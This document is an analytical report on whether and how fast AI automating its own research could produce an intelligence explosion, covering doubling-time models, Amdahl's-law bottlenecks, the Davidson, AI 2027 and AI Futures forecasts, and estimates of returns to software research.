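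In the simplified series, the tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. No factory could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, so the equations would fail and the doubling times would have to stop shrinking long before the twentieth doubling.

### When the acceleration starts and stops

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or AI could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, partly because training takes time. An AI could rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

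Suppose, in the simplified series, that each new generation of computers takes at least three months. While people do the work, speed doubles every two years. After AI takes over, successive generations take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. The acceleration lasts less than four years. Growth then continues at the fastest rate it reached, with computers becoming 16 times as fast every year, compared with about 1.4 times when people did the work.

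Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go roughly as follows if each round of improvement multiplies ability by a constant factor. Growth is exponential at first, at a human pace. As AI takes on more of the research, the time between generations falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace. Eventually ability approaches an upper limit and growth slows.

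The fast phase could begin when generation times start to fall, and its acceleration would end when they reached their minimum. Over a long timescale, the path would resemble the tenfold jump in the table, with one steady doubling time replaced by a much shorter one. If generation times fell from years to days within a few months, people might see little difference between this path and the jump.

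Generation times can fall without a switch, however. If every trip took 10% less time than the one before, generation times would fall from the start without any new cause. If the first trip took 12 months, the whole series would end after 120 months. A switch requires generation times to hold roughly steady, or fall slowly, until a new cause makes them fall much faster.

Other limits could take effect before generation times reach their minimum. AI might reach the best performance possible with its hardware, its basic design or its training data. Money could also be a limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives that if a project must pay to borrow, and can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of its capital, its capital grows at most exponentially in the long run.

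Nobody can identify a singularity in advance from growth over a limited period. Ord gives the example of monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%, a pattern that could continue forever without a singularity. Growth that looks unremarkable now could also become explosive at a higher level of ability. An exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord recommends also tracking how fast generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report them.

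Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A singularity would appear on both scales, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Some measures can reach infinity without ability being unlimited, though. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were.

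In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

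## Why could the last step of automating AI research matter most?

AI can make research ten times as fast only if it speeds up nearly all of the work, because the parts that stay slow come to take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 50 days, so it goes twice as fast. If AI instantly does 90 days' worth of the work, the project goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99 days' worth, the project goes 100 times as fast.

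If a share f of the work becomes instant and nothing can replace the rest, research speeds up by at most 1/(1 − f), a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The remaining work consists of bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and which limit total output however fast the other tasks become. In a project that takes 100 days, automating the first 50 days of work only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 automated days multiplies it by ten.

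### When other tasks can make up for a bottleneck

Researchers can often use more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. A team with unlimited free programming can check its code more carefully and waste fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily tasks substitute for one another by an elasticity, here called s. When s = 0, tasks can't replace each other at all. When s is between 0 and 1, they can do so partly, and the ceiling on the speed-up is

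(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − s))

This assumes that all tasks matter equally and that people split their time evenly among the tasks AI can't do. With s = 0.5, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1/(1 − f)². One factor of 1/(1 − f) comes from the unlimited supply of automated work, and the other from people moving to the remaining tasks. Automating half the work then allows a speed-up of at most 4 times, and automating 90% allows at most 100 times.

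| Share automated | Ceiling if s = 0 | Ceiling if s = 0.5 | Ceiling if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At s = 1 or above there is no ceiling, because enough automated work can make up for any shortage of the rest. So two people who agree that AI will soon do 90% of research can still disagree widely about what will follow.

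### How steady automation could turn slow progress fast

No AI works instantly, so research speed also depends on how fast AI does the tasks it automates. The next table assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that AI does the automated ones 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people.

| Share automated | Research speed-up, AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
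|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest, raising AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times that of people makes research only 8% faster. The same improvement makes research ten times as fast if AI does all the work. Faster AI therefore does little to speed up research on the next AI until the last step is automated, after which research speeds up in proportion to the AI. This may explain why a slow takeoff would turn fast.

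The last step has a large effect only if AI is already far faster than people at the tasks it does. If AI is ten times as fast, automating the last 1% of the work raises the research speed-up from 9.2 times to 10 times, a change that might go unnoticed.

Progress can also accelerate before the last step, even if automation proceeds steadily. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original research work every year and does its part instantly, with s = 0. Research is then twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine years as it was at the start. The first five years produce about 7 years' worth of progress at the old pace, the next four produce about 16, and the following 11 months produce about 25.

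If AI instead automates half of the *remaining* work every two years, research speed doubles every two years and automation never becomes complete.

### Crossover and weak links

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a related turning point he called the "crossover", after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's work.

The crossover could come well before the last bottleneck is removed. An AI that does 90% of the research is doing most of the work on its successor. But if it works 100 times as fast as people, doubling its speed makes research only 4% faster, because the 10% that people still do takes up most of the time.

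The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied automation across whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some tasks cheap, tasks that are hard to improve take up a rising share of spending and hold back growth. They found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady growth, much like the halving example. Growth could become explosive if machines did all the work of producing new ideas.

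In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They expect automation to speed up growth only gradually, over decades, because people would still do some essential tasks after machines took over most others. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will suddenly take off. But AI research is much narrower, and more of it happens on computers, so it may run out of weak links sooner.

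### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Davidson published a model of how AI would speed up its own development. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he wanted to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. An AI counted as able to do a job if it was smart enough, even if it would also need a robot body for physical tasks such as fixing a pipe.

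Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, meaning the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. He thought AI able to do every job would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, with 10,000 times the most likely. In the model, investment grows at its usual rate until the world recognizes AI's importance, in about 2034, and then at roughly the wartime growth rate of munitions. AI also helps improve software and chips. Davidson based the strength of the bottlenecks on economic studies of similar situations, and his value corresponds to s = 2/3, as in the last column of the first table.

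He ran the model many times, drawing values for its 16 main parameters and about 50 others from ranges he thought plausible. In the typical result, AI went from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow within 1 to 12 months.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation that shows why the end of the takeoff would go so fast. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AI can do the whole job, a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training such an AI requires so many chips that a tenth of them could afterwards run 100 million copies. Those copies would finish the doubling in about two weeks, which the original rounds up to a month. This assumes that they can work in parallel without waiting for each other or for experiments.

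Astral Codex Ten changed the settings in an online version of the model and found that the explosion disappeared if extra parallel researchers added almost nothing, or if research tasks could hardly replace one another. According to the blog, both settings are out of line with ordinary economic data, but 100 million disembodied workers would be a very unusual workforce. Davidson's "conservative" settings also removed the explosion, even with those two values back to normal, so the result is less robust than it first appears.

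The dates from Davidson's model are outdated. Astral Codex Ten reported its forecast for human-level AI as 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the original date as 2040, and says that updating the model with newer data on computing power and software moves it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, builds on Davidson's and gives 2034. Neither model was meant to describe in detail what happens after AI takes over all AI research.

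### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out four milestones. They assumed that AI would reach the first in March 2027 and that the computing power used in training runs would not increase after that. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI's help and how much AI would speed them up.

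| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Median time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best researcher, also 30 times as fast and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
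| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best person | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the four years would fall to zero. Otherwise, more than a century of human work would fit into about a year. But their 80% range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and the last gap could take people working without AI anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years.

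The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only five times as fast. People still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. Much of the gain comes from using the extra coding capacity to save other resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a company could speed up research 1.5 to 3 times by concentrating its chips on one urgent project after another, since the coders would always have the next experiment ready. Running smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and catching errors before and during experiments might add about the same. With some minor adjustments, the combined estimate was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

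They estimated the speed-up from a superhuman researcher in three ways. Extending their method for the coder gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The second method started with a company whose staff all worked 30 times as fast. The company would then have much less computing power for experiments per hour of thought, so they cut the gain to 7 times. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by a fraction because copies of the same AI lack variety, which gave 26. The third method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, gave 24.

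They were pleased that two methods agreed on about 25, but the methods weren't independent. Both used the factor of 2.5, which came from a survey of eight of their friends and acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reduction for scarce computing power was based partly on a poll of six people.

In this forecast, automating the rest of AI research raises its speed from 5 times to 25 times. This last step of automation matters a great deal, but the next gain, from 25 times to 250 times, is larger. It comes from AI becoming better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments.

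### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecast with a new model in December 2025. The first milestone is now an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all the company's researchers. In the model, AI then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or stops progressing because it lacks computing power.

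The model's inputs include the growth of computing power, the size of the human workforce, the supply of chips for experiments and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The model tracks coding separately from "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the original version, the group estimated when coding would be fully automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon measurements to a level it thought would be enough.

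With Lifland's settings, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 in the new model, about five years later than in the comparable version of the earlier one. About two of those years came from lower estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The earlier model assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would already provide half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, or 2.2 times if the full speed-up is 5 times. The new model has a smaller speed-up at the halfway point, so more of the gain comes near the end. A programming error explained half of this difference.

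Lifland's own median estimate for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2032, after adjusting for what he thought the model missed. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years, compared with the model's 26% and 43%. He raised the figures partly because the model left out AI's help with building chips and factories.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. The group had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half.

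In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. He expected an automated coder when the speed-up reached 20 times. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The AI Futures Project also began to simulate the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower.

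By November, after METR had reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

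Changes this large within a year are a reason not to rely on any single date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The August method depends much less on this parameter, but it requires an estimate of how much AI really speeds up programmers. Sarma and colleagues recommended that independent experts test such models as rigorously as they test climate models.

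### A switch, or a steep part of one curve?

The AI Futures Project's model uses the same formulas before and after each milestone, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's model lets the speed-up rise smoothly between milestones, so neither contains a jump. But what limits progress still changes. While people do the bottleneck tasks, research can go only as fast as they do. Once AI does everything, the pace depends on how good the AI is and how many chips it has.

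As with Moravec's model, whether this counts as a switch depends largely on how long the change takes. In the AI 2027 forecast, the speed-up rises from 5x to 250x in about eight months.

It also depends on whether the last step happens at all. The AI Futures Model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI can do all the coding once it reaches some finite level of ability. If the curve leveled off at exactly 100%, each further step in ability would eventually automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, as in the halving example, and people would always have some coding to do. The AI Futures Project thinks that is unrealistic because it expects AI to eventually do every coding task better than people.

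This assumption is reasonable for coding, where it is often easy to check whether a program works. It is weaker for research judgment, which may depend on results that take months to arrive. It also doesn't cover tasks that people keep for themselves because they want to.

### Could a bottleneck postpone the fast phase indefinitely?

If people must always do one essential task that nothing can replace, the speed of research has a ceiling and can't keep increasing forever. But the ceiling may be very high, so there could still be a fast phase. With 1% of the work left to people, research could be up to 100 times as fast as before, enough to make a century's progress in a year.

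Critics cite Amdahl's law to argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could make the task more productive without making it faster. If AI chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, progress would be three times as fast even if each experiment took as long as before.

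The reply is sound, because the law limits how quickly a fixed list of tasks gets done, and better choices can shorten the list while reaching the same result. But it works only if there is a lot of room for better choices. In the survey of eight researchers, the median estimate was that a company would make progress about three times as fast if all its staff had the best employee's judgment instead of typical judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI's judgment could eventually surpass that of the best people by a factor of 1,000 or more, but there is no direct evidence for a number that large.

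Skeptics mention experiments more often than any other bottleneck. In their version of Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, a few thousand AI researchers do all the work that doesn't need a long training run or a new chip factory, and the other millions sit idle. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the opposing view, that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. It attributes about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 to better algorithms. The limit chips place on experiments also affects whether an explosion could continue after AI takes over the research.

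AI shows early signs of catching up in judgment. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The test covered only tasks whose answers can be checked, so it may have missed the kind of judgment that is hardest to automate. Halstead also thought that AI's unreliable reasoning or poor alignment with what people want could become the bottleneck for coding. To allow for unforeseen delays, he made a quarter of his simulated takeoffs last at least six months.

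METR looked for bottlenecks during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's November 2026 report as finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, although people still directed the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check it. A bottleneck might also go unnoticed until AI speeds up the work around it. For example, a week of human review is a small part of a year-long project but would take up most of a ten-day one.

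Approval differs from the other bottlenecks because people can choose to keep it. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to produce a new system, including one month for people to test it and decide whether to use it. If AI made everything else instant, the laboratory could produce a new system every month. Each system might also improve on the last by more than before, so progress could speed up more than twelvefold even with a fixed review time. A rule limiting how much more capable each system could be would prevent that, for as long as every leading laboratory followed it. The AI Futures Project leaves this possibility out of its forecasts because it assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

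## Would progress feed itself once AI does the research?

Replacing human researchers with faster AI would speed up progress once. Progress would keep getting faster only if each improvement in AI made the next one arrive sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy model in which AI writes research papers on a fixed stock of chips. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AIs.

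Suppose the first doubling in the number of AIs takes two papers and two months, and research speed doubles along with the number of AIs. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months however many doublings follow. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

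The second case is a software intelligence explosion, which runs on better software alone. Even if it fizzles, progress can be fast for a while. If AI took over research and cut the software doubling time to one month, and each doubling took 35% longer than the last, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with how much the best AI systems have recently improved in a year with more and better chips. People might call that year a fast phase, even though progress would have been slowing since the first month.

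### The research equation

Most estimates of whether progress would feed itself start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 because improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

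While people do the research, better software doesn't add to L. Once AI does all of it, research labor equals the stock of chips, C, multiplied by software efficiency. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth equation for software is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of software and p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds λ to the exponent by supplying more labor, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

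The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when p is. But r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and p = 1.1. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for both the exponent that this report calls p and the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. Ord uses r for the exponent, so an r of 2 means that each doubling takes half as long as the last. If r is λ/β, an r of 2 with λ = 0.6 means that each doubling takes 81% as long as the last.

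Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work. If labor and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the two effects in the equation must balance, so λ times the growth rate of labor equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labor. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Equivalently, r is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

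Ord objects that an equation about efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of an AI that gets no smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated r in several fields of software, measuring research input by the number of researchers in each field. Forethought considers their estimate for computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI. That estimate comes from comparing the growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard.

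Forethought then allowed for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better use of a model after training and new abilities, and estimated r at roughly 1 to 4. It lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because researchers could no longer run more and larger experiments every year.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) added an estimate for language models, but they thought the existing data could not settle the question.

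Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, began with the computer vision figure of 1.4. They doubled it to 2.8 because cheaper training also allows smarter models, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 3 because the stock of chips would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for easy gains that people and weaker AI would use up by 2030, which left a median of 1.2.

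| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning from less data, mainly in games | 1.6 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Forethought | AI software, with a fixed stock of chips | | 0.5–2 |
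| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, once AI does the research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Several of these figures rest on computer vision, so they are less independent than they look. The adjustments also matter more than the starting point. Without the doubling for smarter models, Davidson and Houlden's other steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would fizzle out. As a check, they estimated r separately from efficiency alone and got between 1 and 2, but that estimate leaves out the reductions for a fixed stock of chips and for easy gains running out.

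### How much progress would the loop bring?

An r above 1 doesn't show how far progress would go, so Davidson and Houlden simulated it. Their simulations start when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. The simulations draw four inputs from the ranges in the table.

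| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in speed from doubling the number of AI researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

The immediate speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labor. In a simple version of the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by another factor of 5.5, for a total of 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the gains.

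The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. One estimate assumes that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person learning until age 30, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a 10,000-fold improvement. It includes a guess that software could improve at least another 10,000-fold beyond that, partly because people spend little of their lives studying AI and brains must obey physical constraints that software can avoid.

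In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year. In about 20%, at least ten years did. "AI progress" includes the usual contribution from chips, which Davidson and Houlden take to be half of the total, so software alone has to make six years' worth of software progress in a year to count as three years of AI progress. They don't trust the exact numbers. They mainly conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. They roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027.

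Most of the gain in a typical simulation comes from the immediate speed-up. With all four inputs at their medians, software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at a little over 9 times after about three months and falls below 3 times by the end of the year. This adds up to about three and a quarter years of AI progress, but the feedback loop adds only about 16% to the speed. If r starts at 3.6 and the other inputs stay the same, progress also peaks after about three months, but at more than 200 times its recent pace, which looks much more like a fast phase that feeds itself.

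### Capability and efficiency

All of these estimates treat better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. The numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed, and tasks can only partly replace one another.

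An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit overall progress, as in the bottleneck formula. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to divide the same chips among them. The workforce of AI researchers then stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, so growth slows.

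For efficiency, Tadepalli calculates the same ratio as before, but uses the cost of running a model, where earlier estimates mostly used the cost of training one. The running cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of better hardware. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two continuous growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

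For capability, he had to estimate how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. He used METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of its growth to better software. From the time people needed for METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The capability return is then

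(rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − s) × growth rate of research labor)

where s is the elasticity between tasks from the bottleneck formula. Better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year, and with s = 0.61 the return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research input would therefore raise the ceiling that human bottlenecks place on research about 11-fold.

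In the model, an explosion happens only if both returns are above 1. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
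| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the central estimate because the ranges for s and for the spread of task lengths extend much further down than up. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80% of draws. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

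The estimated return depends heavily on which of the four sources for efficiency growth is used. The price of running models alone would give a return of about 1.4, while the lowest estimate alone would give 0.1. The return also depends on how research input is measured. Staff at leading companies have more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would put the return above 4. Tadepalli's measurements also cover different periods, with staff growth starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate starting in April 2024.

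The capability return looks safer, but it depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli based his central estimate of the spread of task lengths on only the 15 of his 96 sampled tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour would lower the estimated return to about 1.4.

Even if both conditions hold, an explosion with a return of 1.07 would barely accelerate at first. If λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, p is about 1.04, and software efficiency would have to double about 25 times before progress became twice as fast.

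In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, but an explosion is possible if that share shrinks fast enough. If the model is right, the fast phase could build up gradually and might have no clear starting point.

For the same reason, the model can't describe what happens if AI does take over all research. It also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. If AI became better than the best people at choosing what to study, the model would include this only as an increase in efficiency, although in other forecasts such judgment drives much of an explosion.

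### Do experiments need more chips?

Whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research chips in two ways. Counting all research chips, they got 2.58, which means labor can replace chips fairly easily. Counting only experiments about as large as the biggest training runs, they got a value close to zero, which means labor can barely replace chips.

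Davidson's earlier essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that the maximum speedup in software progress depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips. With an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labor and chips have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 limits progress to twice as fast. The essay quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

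Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also rely more on small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Methods that improve a model after training often need few chips.

None of this increases the number of experiments at the largest scale, because the largest scale is whatever the available chips allow. But Davidson and Houlden point out that this number didn't grow in the past either, since training runs grew along with the stock of chips, yet software still improved quickly.

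That reply is only partly convincing, because past researchers did get to work at ever larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then estimated how much each would help at the largest scale. Tadepalli reports that their estimates account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 didn't depend on scale. This is the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates. If most software progress comes from methods that help only when run on more chips, much of it could stop when the stock of chips stops growing.

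A shortage of chips would therefore at least slow the fast phase. It could also shorten the phase by stopping the acceleration when progress reached the ceiling, or prevent the loop from sustaining itself. Counting experiment chips as a research input would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8. Even then, automating research could bring a large one-off speed-up. The stock of chips would probably keep growing, though, which would raise the ceiling and make a fast phase more likely than these calculations imply.

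### The time needed to train new models

Training a leading model takes months, so progress might have to wait for each new one. Forethought argues that companies could use part of every software improvement to shorten training. Suppose a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could finish the next run in three weeks and use the remaining tenfold improvement to train a better model.

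Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulations by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion, software would then have to double about six times, rather than five, before progress became twice as fast. The share of simulations with three years of progress in one year changed by only about a percentage point.

Retraining would therefore delay the fast phase and make it build up more gradually, but probably wouldn't prevent it. But this argument assumes that training can keep getting shorter. After five halvings, a three-month run would have to finish in under three days. The acceleration would end once training couldn't get any shorter.

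### When the easy gains run out

Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so r must fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden assume it falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 then drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, while an r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72% of it. Falling returns shorten the fast phase in both cases, but much more in the first. Davidson and Houlden admit the assumption could easily be wrong, since returns might collapse long before the limit or stay high until software has almost reached it.

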